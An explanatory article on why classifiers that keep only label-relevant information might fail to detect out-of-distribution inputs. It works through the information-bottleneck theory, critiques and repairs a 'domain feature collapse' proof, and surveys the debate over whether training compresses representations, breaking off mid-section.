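# Why classifiers that keep only label information can fail on new domains: the information-bottleneck argument and its limits

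## What does it mean for a classifier to keep only what predicts the label?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples, such as microscope images of colon tissue, each with the name of its tissue type. Classifiers often handle inputs unlike their training data badly. One explanation comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Training rewards a classifier only for predicting labels. According to this argument, a well-trained classifier therefore discards whatever does not help predict the label, including features that would have shown that an input was unlike the training data. If that is right, the failure comes from learning the task well, and more training on the same data cannot fix it.

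The argument leans on a handful of exact definitions, and it is easy to slide from one of them to its neighbour without noticing.

### Two ways to fail

Suppose a colon-pathology classifier receives a photograph of a handwritten digit. The sensible response is to refuse. But an ordinary classifier ends in a softmax, a step that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one over the tissue types, and "none of these" is not on the list. The digit comes out as some kind of colon tissue. The simplest safeguard is to look at the largest probability and reject the input when it falls below a threshold, in the hope that a digit will leave the probabilities spread out. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, tried this with a network they had trained on colon images. At a threshold that let through 95% of genuine colon images, 38.2% of the digits got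 through as well. (Their abstract gives 53% for digits, but in their detailed results 53% is the average over eight foreign datasets.)

Let P be the distribution of the training data. Researchers call inputs from other distributions out-of-distribution, or OOD. OOD *detection* means flagging inputs whose true label is none of the training classes, so accepting the digit is a detection failure. OOD *generalization* means labelling inputs correctly, with the same classes, after the distribution has shifted from P to another distribution Q. For example, a slide from another hospital may have a darker stain but still show one of the known tissue types, and the classifier should name that type. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates both problems with a driving system trained in sunshine, which should still recognise a car in snow but should reject a deer if its classes did not include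 deer.

These demands can conflict. A system that rejected every snowy picture would never mislabel a car in snow, but it couldn't be used in winter. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) follow the usual division, in which detection handles new classes and generalization handles familiar classes in new surroundings. But they allow exceptions for high-risk jobs such as classifying medical images, where designers may want the system to reject anything that departs from the training data, including the darkly stained slide.

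Shifts also differ in what they change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the rule that links input to label, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, slides might be darker in the new domain without any change to the diagnosis. Under *concept shift*, the rule itself changes, as when pathologists redraw the border between two grades of tumour and the same image now needs a different label.

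For detection, it also matters whether an input comes from a new domain or belongs to a new class within the same domain. A *domain* is the context that a set of inputs shares, such as pathology slides or satellite images, and a single-domain dataset has just one. The digit is *out-of-domain* OOD because it comes from another domain. A slide of a tissue type missing from the training set is *in-domain* OOD because it looks like the other slides and only its class is new. Yang, Kar and colleagues built their in-domain tests by holding back a third of the classes in each dataset.

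### Scoring a detector

Papers on OOD detection mostly report two metrics, and a small example with 20 colon slides and 5 digits shows how both work. Each image's score is the softmax confidence, so a high score means the image looks normal. Sixteen of the slides score 0.99, three score 0.70 and one scores 0.50. The digits score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30.

FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set so that 95% of the normal inputs pass. Here that means 19 of the 20 slides, which puts the threshold at 0.70. Two of the five digits also pass, so FPR@95 is 40%. Lower is better. Chance is 95%, not 50%, because a score unrelated to the image would pass digits at the same rate as slides. The 38.2% for real digits is poor for such an easy task, but much better than chance.

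The term "false positive" can mislead because an accepted input counts as positive here, whereas in medicine a positive is usually an alarm. A false positive here is a foreign input accepted by mistake. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark framework, follows this convention, and Yang, Kar and colleagues ran their tests on a later version of its software. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, treats foreign inputs as the positives but still ties FPR@95 to 95% of the normal data.

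AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn normal input scores higher than a randomly drawn foreign one, with ties counting half. The 20 slides and 5 digits make 100 pairs. The sixteen confident slides score higher than every digit (80 pairs), the three middling slides score higher than three digits each (9 pairs), and the last slide scores higher than two. The slide therefore scores higher in 91 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 91%, compared with 50% for chance.

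The same detector has an AUROC of 91% but accepts two out of five digits at the FPR@95 threshold. The measures differ because the least confident slides set that threshold, while AUROC averages over all the slides. If the three middling slides scored 0.97 instead of 0.70, FPR@95 would drop from 40% to zero, but AUROC would rise only to 97%.

### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity A that takes the value a with probability p(a),

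H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a choice among four equally likely tissue types has 2, and something that always comes out the same has none. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, after one learns B. Mutual information is the difference:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

If the shape of the glands always narrows four equally likely tissue types down to two equally likely ones, then shape and type share 1 bit of mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) point out in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that any reversible recoding leaves it unchanged. A photographic negative therefore carries as much information about the tissue as the print does, and so does an encrypted copy of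 the print if one has the key. Mutual information measures how much information a representation contains, not how hard that information is to extract.

Conditional mutual information asks how much B reveals about A to someone who already knows C:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C).

The conditional mutual information I(A;B | C) can be smaller than I(A;B) or, less obviously, larger. For example, if A and B are the results of two independent fair coin tosses, I(A;B) is zero. But if C is whether the two results match, someone who knows C can work out B from A, so I(A;B | C) is one bit.

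The last tool is the data-processing inequality. Let X be the input, Y its label, and Z the *representation*, the internal features that a network computes from X and from which it predicts Y. Since the network computes Z from X without access to the label,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing cannot give Z any information about the tissue that the slide lacked. This holds even if there is random noise inside the network, provided the noise is independent of the label.

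All of these quantities depend on the probability distribution, so the same network can have different values under different distributions. If every slide in P has the same purple stain, then stain has zero entropy under P, and its mutual information with Z is zero for *any* Z, even one that copies the slide pixel by pixel. If we add an equal number of slides with a green stain, stain has 1 bit of entropy under the mixture, and the pixel-by-pixel copy contains all of it, even though the network's weights haven't changed.

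In practice, the distribution is often just the training set. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) explain in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that in supervised learning, the information quantities refer to the empirical distribution of the training examples, in which each image typically occurs once and has one label. If the training set has 1,024 different images, all equally likely, X has exactly 10 bits of entropy, regardless of the entropy of slides in general. The label also becomes a deterministic function of the image, even if two pathologists would disagree about it.

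### Sufficient and minimal

A representation is *sufficient* for the label if it keeps all the information that X has about Y. Formally, I(X;Y|Z) = 0: once one knows Z, going back to the original image adds nothing about the label. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, show that this is equivalent to I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The proof takes one step. The information that X and Z jointly have about Y adds up in two ways,

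I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z),

and the second term on the left is zero because Z comes from X alone. So I(X;Y|Z) is precisely the shortfall I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), and the one vanishes when the other does.

A representation can meet this definition without discarding any information, and the raw image itself does. To exclude such trivial cases, statisticians define a *minimal* sufficient representation as one that can be computed from every other sufficient representation. It has the smallest I(X;Z) of any sufficient representation.

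A toy input X, made of three independent fair bits, shows the difference. The first bit is the label Y (tumour or healthy), the second is a detail that varies within each class, such as whether the glands lie close together, and the third is the background (light or dark). X therefore has 3 bits of entropy, 1 of which is about the label.

| What Z keeps | Bits about X | Bits about the label | Other bits | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
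|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits (Z = X) | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Label and background | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Label only (Z = Y) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Detail and background | 2 | 0 | 2 | No | No |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

A classifier can reach perfect accuracy from any of the first three rows, so perfect accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network still holds the background bit. A network that has learned the label has a sufficient representation, but the claim that it has kept only the label, which is minimality, needs a separate argument.

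The bits in the table add up, and they do so in general. For any Z that a network computes from X,

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The first term on the right is the information Z carries about the label. The second is what Z reveals about the input once the label is known, which Federici and colleagues call superfluous information. If Z is sufficient, the first term is fixed at I(X;Y), so Z can be made smaller only by reducing the second. In the toy example, the second term starts at 2 bits, one of detail and one of background, and minimality removes both.

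"Superfluous" here means unnecessary for predicting Y under P. A hospital that wanted to know which scanner produced a slide might find only the background bit useful.

### The information bottleneck

The idea of compressing a signal down to what matters for another variable goes back to Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. They were addressing a gap in the theory of lossy compression, which gives the shortest code for a signal at a given level of distortion, but only once someone has decided what counts as distortion. In their example, a transcript of speech is orders of magnitude smaller than the recording and preserves every word, so it loses nothing of value for speech recognition but nearly everything needed to identify the speaker. They proposed choosing a second variable, Y, and defining the relevant part of the signal X as the information it carries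 about Y.

The resulting objective is to choose the representation that minimizes

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

The first term raises the loss by one for every bit that Z keeps about the input, and the second lowers it by β for every bit that Z keeps about the label. At β = 0 only the first term remains, and the best Z maps every input to the same point. Kolchinsky and colleagues, among others, attach β to the compression term and maximize, so a large β has the opposite effect.

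In the toy example with β = 4, keeping all three bits gives an objective value of 3 − 4 = −1. Keeping label and background gives −2, keeping the label alone gives −3, and keeping nothing gives 0. Lower is better, so keeping the label alone is best. This holds for every finite β above 1, because detail and background each add 1 to the objective and provide no further information about the label. Below 1, keeping the label adds more to the objective than its predictive value subtracts, so keeping nothing is best. The two choices tie at exactly 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that this jump from keeping nothing to keeping the minimal sufficient representation is general when the label is a deterministic function of the input. With noisy labels the trade-off is more gradual, and raising β can lead the best representation to preserve finer distinctions among inputs.

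Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to deep networks. Each layer of a standard network computes its values from the previous layer, so by the data-processing inequality, later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer has lost. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that each layer should keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the previous layer. Ideally, this produces an approximately minimal sufficient representation.

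They also argued that compression is necessary for generalization, because a representation with very many distinct values can seem informative about the labels of a finite sample by luck. The possible error in the estimated label information grows with the number of values and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Generalization here means performance on fresh examples from P, the distribution that supplied the training data, so the argument gives no guarantee under a shifted distribution Q.

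Tishby and Zaslavsky did not claim that ordinary training reaches the ideal point; they saw "no reason to believe" that it would. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes later measurements, which conflict even on whether networks compress their inputs during training. The usual training loss lacks the bottleneck objective's explicit penalty on I(X;Z).

The argument about new domains starts from minimality. In a single-domain dataset of tissue slides, the features that all slides share don't help distinguish tissue types, so any information a representation keeps about them falls under the superfluous term. Yang, Kar and colleagues treat supervised training as a form of the bottleneck objective and derive from this a theorem that the best representation contains no information about the domain.

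## How does the argument derive failure in new domains?

Yang, Kar and colleagues published their theorem in December 2025 and named the loss of domain information *domain feature collapse*. A detector that uses a representation Z without that information would have no basis for flagging a handwritten digit among colon slides.

The theorem is about detection and does not predict mislabelling after a shift. If only the domain features change and Z contains no information about them, the classifier should still label the known tissue types correctly.

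### What the theorem assumes

Each input X has two parts. The class features X_y distinguish one class from another, and the domain features X_d show what kind of image it is. On a colon slide, the shape of the glands might belong to X_y and the stain to X_d. The proof relies on six assumptions:

- X_d and X_y are independent in the training data: I(X_d;X_y) = 0.
- X_y alone determines the label: H(Y|X_y) = 0.
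- All training inputs come from one domain. Formally, a function of X_d names the domain, and its value is the same for every training input.
- The network computes Z from X without any randomness: H(Z|X) = 0.
- Z is sufficient for the label: I(X;Y|Z) = 0.
- No other sufficient representation has a lower value of I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), which makes Z minimal.

The conclusion is that I(X_d;Z) = 0.

Under the one-domain assumption, X_d must still vary within the domain. If it were constant, it would share no information with any variable, and the theorem would be trivially true of every Z. Yang, Kar and colleagues exclude that case by requiring their variables to have positive entropy. For example, the stain may be darker on some slides than on others, as long as every shade still indicates a pathology slide.

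The proof also doesn't need the single-domain assumption. Yang, Kar and colleagues infer from it that X_d has no information about the label, but this doesn't follow. Suppose one laboratory prepared most of the tumour slides and stains its slides darker than the others do. Every image is still a pathology slide, yet the stain helps to predict the label. The conclusion follows instead from the first two assumptions together, that the label depends only on X_y and that X_y is independent of X_d. Having a single domain may make that independence more plausible.

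### The purple dinosaur

Yang, Kar and colleagues illustrate the idea with Barney, the purple dinosaur of children's television. To put the example in the theorem's terms, suppose that every training picture shows Barney and that the label is what he is doing, singing or sleeping. He is purple in every picture, so his colour doesn't help predict the label, and a representation Z can drop it without losing accuracy. A classifier using Z would then label a sleeping green dinosaur "sleeping", and nothing in Z would indicate that it isn't Barney.

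If the dataset also includes pictures of a yellow bird and the character becomes part of the label, colour helps predict the class. Colour then belongs to X_y instead of X_d, and a classifier that dropped it would lose accuracy.

This is why Yang, Kar and colleagues expect classifiers trained on datasets with many domains to avoid failure in new domains. The wider the range of images, the fewer features they all share. The researchers put the number of domain features at roughly zero for ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose classes range from dog breeds to vehicles. Their follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), describes the domain cues in such datasets as entangled with the classes.

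Suppose there are four equally likely classes, two of satellite images and two of pathology slides. The label has 2 bits of entropy, and one of those bits identifies the domain, because each class belongs to only one domain. Any sufficient Z must therefore carry that bit, however strongly the objective penalizes the amount of information in Z.

### A short proof

The conclusion follows from the identity I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), which splits the information Z contains about the input X into information about the label Y and superfluous information.

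Every sufficient Z has the same amount of label information, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). For sufficient representations, the objective therefore becomes

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) = (1 − β) I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

Only the last term differs between one sufficient Z and another, so β does not affect which is best.

That last term cannot go below zero, and a network can bring it to zero. Since the input determines the label, the network could simply compute Y and use it as Z, and a copy of the label reveals nothing more about the image to someone who already knows the label. So a minimal Z must have

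I(X;Z|Y) = 0.

In words, among images with the same label, Z gives no clue as to which one the network received. X_d is part of the image, so Z gives no clue about X_d either: I(X_d;Z|Y) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information then finishes the proof:

I(X_d;Z) ≤ I(X_d;Y,Z) = I(X_d;Y) + I(X_d;Z|Y) = 0 + 0.

The first zero comes from the independence of X_d and the label, the second from minimality.

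In the three-bit toy image, X_d is the background, and X_y consists of the label and the detail. The minimal Z contains only the label, so it omits the background.

Two of the assumptions are stronger than necessary. The short proof doesn't require the network to be deterministic, so it also covers networks with internal noise, provided the noise is independent of everything else. And if X_d and the label are only nearly independent, the last line still gives I(X_d;Z) ≤ I(X_d;Y) for a minimal Z, so Z can contain only a little information about the domain.

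When labels are noisy, for example because pathologists disagree about some slides, the input no longer determines the label, and a sufficient Z may be unable to discard every superfluous bit. In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) shows that under log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, the minimal representation in this case is the list of class probabilities for the input. Two slides with tumour probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 are both classified as tumour, but Z must represent them differently because the loss depends on the probabilities themselves. The conclusion about domains still holds as long as those probabilities depend on X_y alone, because anything computed from X_y is independent of X_d.

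### The published proof

Yang, Kar and colleagues give a longer derivation. Their Z is a deterministic function of X, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy H(Z). All sufficient representations have the same I(Z;Y), so the task is to find the one with the lowest entropy. That minimum is I(X;Y). They then sort the candidates into three cases.

If Z depends only on X_y, it is independent of X_d and can reach the minimum. If Z depends only on X_d, it has no information about the label, so it is not sufficient. If Z depends on both, the argument is that it must carry information about X_d, which takes up extra entropy, so Z cannot be both sufficient and minimal.

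The first link in that last chain is false. Let X_d and X_y be independent fair bits, and let Z be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ. Z depends on both bits, because flipping either one flips Z. But given only X_d, Z is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X_d;Z) = 0. The same example contradicts a later step in the proof, which assumes that a Z with no information about X_d must be a function of X_y alone.

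If X_y were the label, the XOR alone would be a useless representation, but the inference also fails for sufficient representations. In the toy image, let Z consist of the label and the XOR of detail and background. This Z is sufficient and changes whenever the background changes, yet it contains zero bits of information about the background. Someone who also knew the detail bit could recover the background exactly from Z. Having zero mutual information with X_d is therefore a weaker property than not depending on X_d.

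None of this refutes the theorem, because these representations satisfy its conclusion. They only break one route to it, and the repair is short. For any Z that a network computes from X without randomness,

H(Z) = I(X_y;Z) + I(X_d;Z|X_y).

If Z is sufficient, the first term is at least I(X;Y), because X_y determines the label. The second is at least I(X_d;Z), because for independent X_d and X_y, learning X_y can only add to what Z reveals about X_d. Together,

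H(Z) ≥ I(X;Y) + I(X_d;Z).

So each bit about the domain requires at least one bit of entropy beyond the minimum, and a minimal Z has none to spare.

The theorem also doesn't match its proof. In the statement, the label is a function of both parts, f(X_d, X_y), but the proof assumes that X_y alone determines it. The conclusion holds under the proof's assumption but can fail under the statement's. Suppose the label is "tumour" exactly when the glands are crowded and the stain is dark, and that these are independent fair bits. A "tumour" label then implies a dark stain, and the label has about 0.31 bits of information about the stain. Every sufficient Z must have at least as much, so the conclusion fails.

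### An older result with a happier reading

The repaired inequality is not new. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a more general version. They call a variable N a *nuisance* if it affects the input but is independent of the label, and they show that every sufficient Z satisfies

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the amount of information in Z beyond the minimum. When this excess is zero, Z has no information about any nuisance N. Domain feature collapse is the special case in which N is X_d, but the proof of the general result doesn't require N to be related to domains.

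Achille and Soatto see this loss as an advantage. If a representation contains no nuisance information, the final classifier cannot use it to rely on accidental links in the training set, such as one between background and label. They trained a network to predict 40 attributes of faces, with an explicit penalty on information, and then trained a second network to reconstruct the faces from Z. As they raised the penalty, the reconstructions kept the hair colour, sex and expression of the original but had new backgrounds and hairstyles. Losing the background is useful for predicting expression, but it may be a problem for someone who needs to know whether the photograph came from the usual camera.

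The inequality also covers representations that are close to minimal, but there it gives the collapse argument weaker support. If Z has ten bits more than it needs, it can hold up to ten bits about the domain. In the toy image, a single extra bit could encode the entire background. We can therefore conclude that domain information is gone only if Z is very close to the minimum, and the inequality doesn't show whether ordinary training gets it that close.

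### Everything else would vanish too

Kolchinsky and colleagues show that when the input determines the label, the label itself is an optimal minimal representation, as is any one-to-one recoding of it. In a network without randomness, Z therefore has exactly one value per class.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* trains a network on six of the nine colon tissue types, and the network's representation is a list of 2,048 numbers. If that representation were strictly minimal, it would be compressed to only six possible lists, or at most 2.6 bits. Two slides of the same tissue type would produce identical lists, however different they looked.

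The argument also holds for data from more than one domain. Achille and Soatto prove that for any dataset with discrete labels, one can write the input as a function of the label and a nuisance that is independent of the label. The construction is like lining up all the images of each class in a fixed order and recording each image's relative position in its line. Relative positions are distributed the same way in every class, so an image's position gives no information about its class, but the class and position together identify the image. The nuisance therefore contains everything that distinguishes images of the same class, and a minimal representation has no information about the nuisance.

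This undercuts the contrast between narrow and wide datasets. A minimal representation of the four satellite and pathology classes does keep one bit about the domain, as Yang, Kar and colleagues would expect, but that bit only separates satellite images from pathology slides. Z still has just four values, and a handwritten digit mapped to one of them can't be told apart from a training image. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, a minimal Z would have fewer than 10 bits, and an input from a new domain mapped to one of its values would also look like a training image. The theorem doesn't determine what representation an input from a new domain gets, because it only covers information on the training distribution. But if a single-domain classifier can't detect new domains because their inputs are mapped to known values, an ImageNet classifier should fail for the same reason.

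The argument also implies that every classifier would be unable to distinguish new classes from familiar ones within its own domain. A slide of an unfamiliar tissue type would get the same value of Z as one of the familiar types, and therefore the same softmax confidence as a genuine example of that type. A detector that uses only Z could do no better than guess from the predicted class.

Real classifiers, including the ones Yang, Kar and colleagues trained, do not fail this badly. One of their detectors measures how far an input's representation lies from the average of each training class. If every representation exactly equalled one of the class values, the distance to the nearest average would be zero for slides and digits alike. But the detector's FPR@95 on foreign images, averaged over ten single-domain datasets, was 16.2%, far better than chance. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge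 that their experiments do not show that I(X_d;Z) is zero.

More direct evidence comes from networks trained on coarse labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog", and trained a network on the pairs alone. After training, the representations of each pair formed a tight cluster, which looks like the collapse that minimality requires. But each cluster still had two parts, which an automatic grouping method separated without using the original labels. A simple classifier trained on the resulting groups sorted new images into the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten from the start. Training on the pairs had made the difference between an airplane and a dog small, but had not removed the information needed to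 tell them apart.

Sevetlidis found something similar with photographs of plants and animals. After training a network to recognise only 40 biological families, he could still identify which of 277 species an image showed from the network's representation with 42.9% accuracy, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Narrowing the representation from 512 numbers to 64 reduced this to 31.5%. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, and accuracy was 46.2% before any training on families, so that training removed surprisingly little of the species information.

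Accuracy alone would not have revealed this leftover information, because the final layer can ignore it (Sevetlidis, 2026, *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*).

*Beyond the Class Subspace* itself weakens the claim. It now describes X_d and X_y as only approximately independent, and says that training gives a network "little gradient incentive" to keep domain features, so the representation "tends to attenuate" them. The paper's measurements fit this version much better than a complete loss of domain features. In 38 of 40 dataset splits, the part of Z outside the few directions in which the training images vary most was larger on average for foreign images than for normal ones, so some trace of the domain had survived ordinary training. Variation between images of the same class, which strict minimality would reduce to zero, made up about 90% of the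 variation in Z for photographs of rocks and at most 7% for colon slides.

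## Does ordinary training discard everything but the label?

The collapse theorem applies only to a minimal Z, and the usual training loss does not require Z to be minimal. If ordinary classifiers learn minimal representations anyway, something other than the loss must be the cause.

### What the loss rewards

Most classifiers train on log loss, or cross-entropy. For each training image, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 1 bit and one quarter costs 2. Kolchinsky and colleagues split the average loss into two parts:

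cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + D.

The first part, H(Y|Z), is the uncertainty about the label that remains once one knows Z. The second, D, is never negative and measures how far the final layer's probabilities are from the best ones that Z allows. Since H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y), and training can't change H(Y), a network can lower its loss by raising I(Z;Y) or lowering D. The loss doesn't include I(X;Z), so keeping the background bit of the toy image doesn't raise the loss.

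The bottleneck objective, I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), matches ordinary training only in the limit of infinite β, where a bit about the input costs nothing compared with the value of a bit about the label. Every sufficient Z is then equally good. A finite β gives a very different answer. Suppose that β is above 1 and that each input has one definite label. By the data-processing inequality, Z has at least as much information about the input as about the label, so

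I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y).

A copy of the label reaches this lower bound for every value of β. Kolchinsky and colleagues' β is the reciprocal of the one used here. Their result covers values of their β between 0 and 1, and ordinary training corresponds to a value of 0.

On a plot of I(Z;Y) against I(X;Z), the best achievable representations lie on a diagonal up to the corner where both quantities equal H(Y), and then on a horizontal line to the right. For every finite β above 1, the corner is the optimum, but when β is infinite, all points on the horizontal line are equally good.

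Kolchinsky and colleagues saw this jump in practice. They trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and forced all information through two neurons with added noise. Without a penalty on I(X;Z), those neurons kept about 11.5 bits of information from the image, and each digit's images formed a spread-out cloud. Even a slight penalty shrank each cloud to a compact cluster and reduced the information to about 3.3 bits, just enough to identify one of ten digits.

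The loss does depend on how a network arranges the information in Z. If Z contains the label in a form that the final layer can't use, D is large, so training can lower the loss by separating the classes. That could compress Z as a side effect. The optimizer or the network's design could also compress Z, and researchers have argued about this since 2017.

### The compression dispute

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training compresses by itself. In their experiment, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe it, the inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits, each with one of two labels, and the network had five hidden layers that narrowed from 10 neurons to 3. Each neuron applied tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's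 output into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. On average over 50 runs, I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both rose quickly at first. Then I(X;Z) fell slowly for most of the remaining training, while Z stayed informative about the label.

They attributed the fall to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples for each adjustment to the weights. Once the training error is low, they argued, the adjustments are mostly noise, and the weights drift randomly, which wipes out details that aren't needed to predict the label. They also argued that this compression is why deep networks are accurate on new examples.

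Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) gave counterexamples to all of this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They retrained the same network with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It classified about as well, but I(X;Z) did not fall in any ReLU layer. Tanh and ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits differed in the same way. When they trained the tanh network on the full dataset at every step, which removes the batch noise, it still compressed. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the data also compressed, even though it did badly on the rest.

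They attributed this to tanh outputs piling up near −1 and 1 as training proceeds. Many different outputs then fall into the same few bins, which looks like a loss of information.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the public review of the critique that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information, and they offered a ReLU network that did compress (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, *Information Bottleneck*, 2021). Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression.

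Part of the disagreement came from how the bins were placed. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so Saxe and colleagues had set the bins by the largest output at any point in training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) pointed out in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* that the largest outputs can differ a hundredfold between layers and stages of training, so nearly everything in a layer with small outputs lands in the lowest bin. They instead drew new bin edges for each layer at each stage. Some ReLU networks then compressed, while others that differed only in their random starting weights did not. Over 50 starts, the rises and falls in measured information mostly cancelled out.

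### Why the true value is infinite or constant

Neither side was really measuring I(X;Z). In a standard network, its true value is usually infinite, or else finite but constant.

Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and a layer divides it by 1,000. The outputs all fall between 0 and 0.001, so they look alike, but multiplying by 1,000 recovers the input exactly. Each decimal digit of the input carries about 3.3 bits, and the digits never end, so the layer keeps infinitely many bits.

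In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2019) proved that I(X;Z) is also infinite at every layer of a whole network, for almost every choice of weights. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate it, the theorem applies when the inputs vary continuously and the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, such as tanh. It also covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Plain ReLU needs separate treatment because it can map different inputs to the same output.

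Restricting X to the training examples makes I(X;Z) finite but no more useful. In a tanh network, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same output, so Z identifies the input, and I(X;Z) is log₂ n for n equally likely examples. For the 4,096 strings, that is 12 bits in every layer, both before and after training.

The collapse argument has a problem if Z identifies the training image, because Z then also identifies the image's domain features. In that case I(X_d;Z) = H(X_d), the largest value possible. By the strict definition, such a network keeps all the domain information in its training set.

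The curves from 2017 went down because they showed the information in binned outputs, and the network itself does not bin its outputs. For example, early in training, a single neuron's outputs for four slides of the same tissue type might be 0.11, 0.37, 0.62 and 0.88. With bins of width 0.25, each slide gets its own bin, so the binned output carries 2 bits of information about which slide was shown. Later in training, the outputs might be 0.512, 0.523, 0.534 and 0.546. All four now share a bin, so the measured information is zero, although bins of width 0.01 would still give 2 bits.

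Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) ran this check on the original network in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. With very fine bins, the measured value stayed at about 12 bits in every hidden layer for nearly all of training. The coarser bins had picked up clustering, with inputs of the same class moving closer together. This clustering is a real change in the network, but the choice of bin size determines how close two activations must be to count as the same.

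### Measuring networks that really lose information

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues made the network itself lose detail by adding random noise to every neuron's output, during training as well as measurement. Later layers receive only the sum of signal and noise, so they can't reliably recover differences much smaller than the noise. This makes I(X;Z) finite and dependent on the weights. In a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, I(X;Z) did fall during training as the clustering increased.

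Rounding has a similar effect without randomness. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that rounded each neuron's output to one of 256 values before passing it on, so they could count the distinct outputs and compute the information exactly. On the 12-bit strings, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network. So the 2017 result was not purely an artefact of binning, and the 2018 objection also held up.

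They also trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits. One narrowed to two neurons, and its hidden layers compressed slightly about halfway through training, but it reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks got above 95%, and their I(X;Z) stayed at its maximum, even with rounding. The same was true of a convolutional network, the standard design for images, in which small filters scan the picture. So in this experiment, the networks accurate enough to be useful lost almost no information.

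Evidence from networks with more extreme rounding supports the premise better. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks whose measured neurons output only 0 or 1. In a large majority of experiments, I(X;Z) ended at least 25% below its peak. In one network trained on handwritten digits, it ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. This is close to the theorem's ideal and suggests that most images had collapsed onto ten patterns, one per digit.

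Even there, the small excess matters because a fraction of a bit can still carry some information about the domain. Part of the fall in I(X;Z) may also have little to do with discarding irrelevant detail. In the examples Nothnagel and Geiger plot, I(X;Z) was highest in the first epoch (the first pass through the training data). They suggest that random starting weights scatter the inputs over many binary patterns, so I(X;Z) starts unusually high.

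With 10,000 test images, the method also gives reliable estimates only for layers of up to about ten binary neurons. In a much wider layer, nearly every image produces its own pattern, so the estimate stays at about 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000) regardless of the true value. The colon-slide classifier's 2,048 real numbers are far beyond this limit.

### Changing what counts as compression

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) responded to the dispute by replacing the quantity itself. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* builds on synergy, the information that several features provide only in combination, as two bits do about their XOR. For an input with N features, their replacement for I(X;Z) is

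(1/2N) Σ [I(X_i;Q) + I(X_−i;Q)],

where X_i is one feature, X_−i is all the others, and Q is a version of the network's output that gives more weight to correct predictions. The value is low when the output depends on many features jointly.

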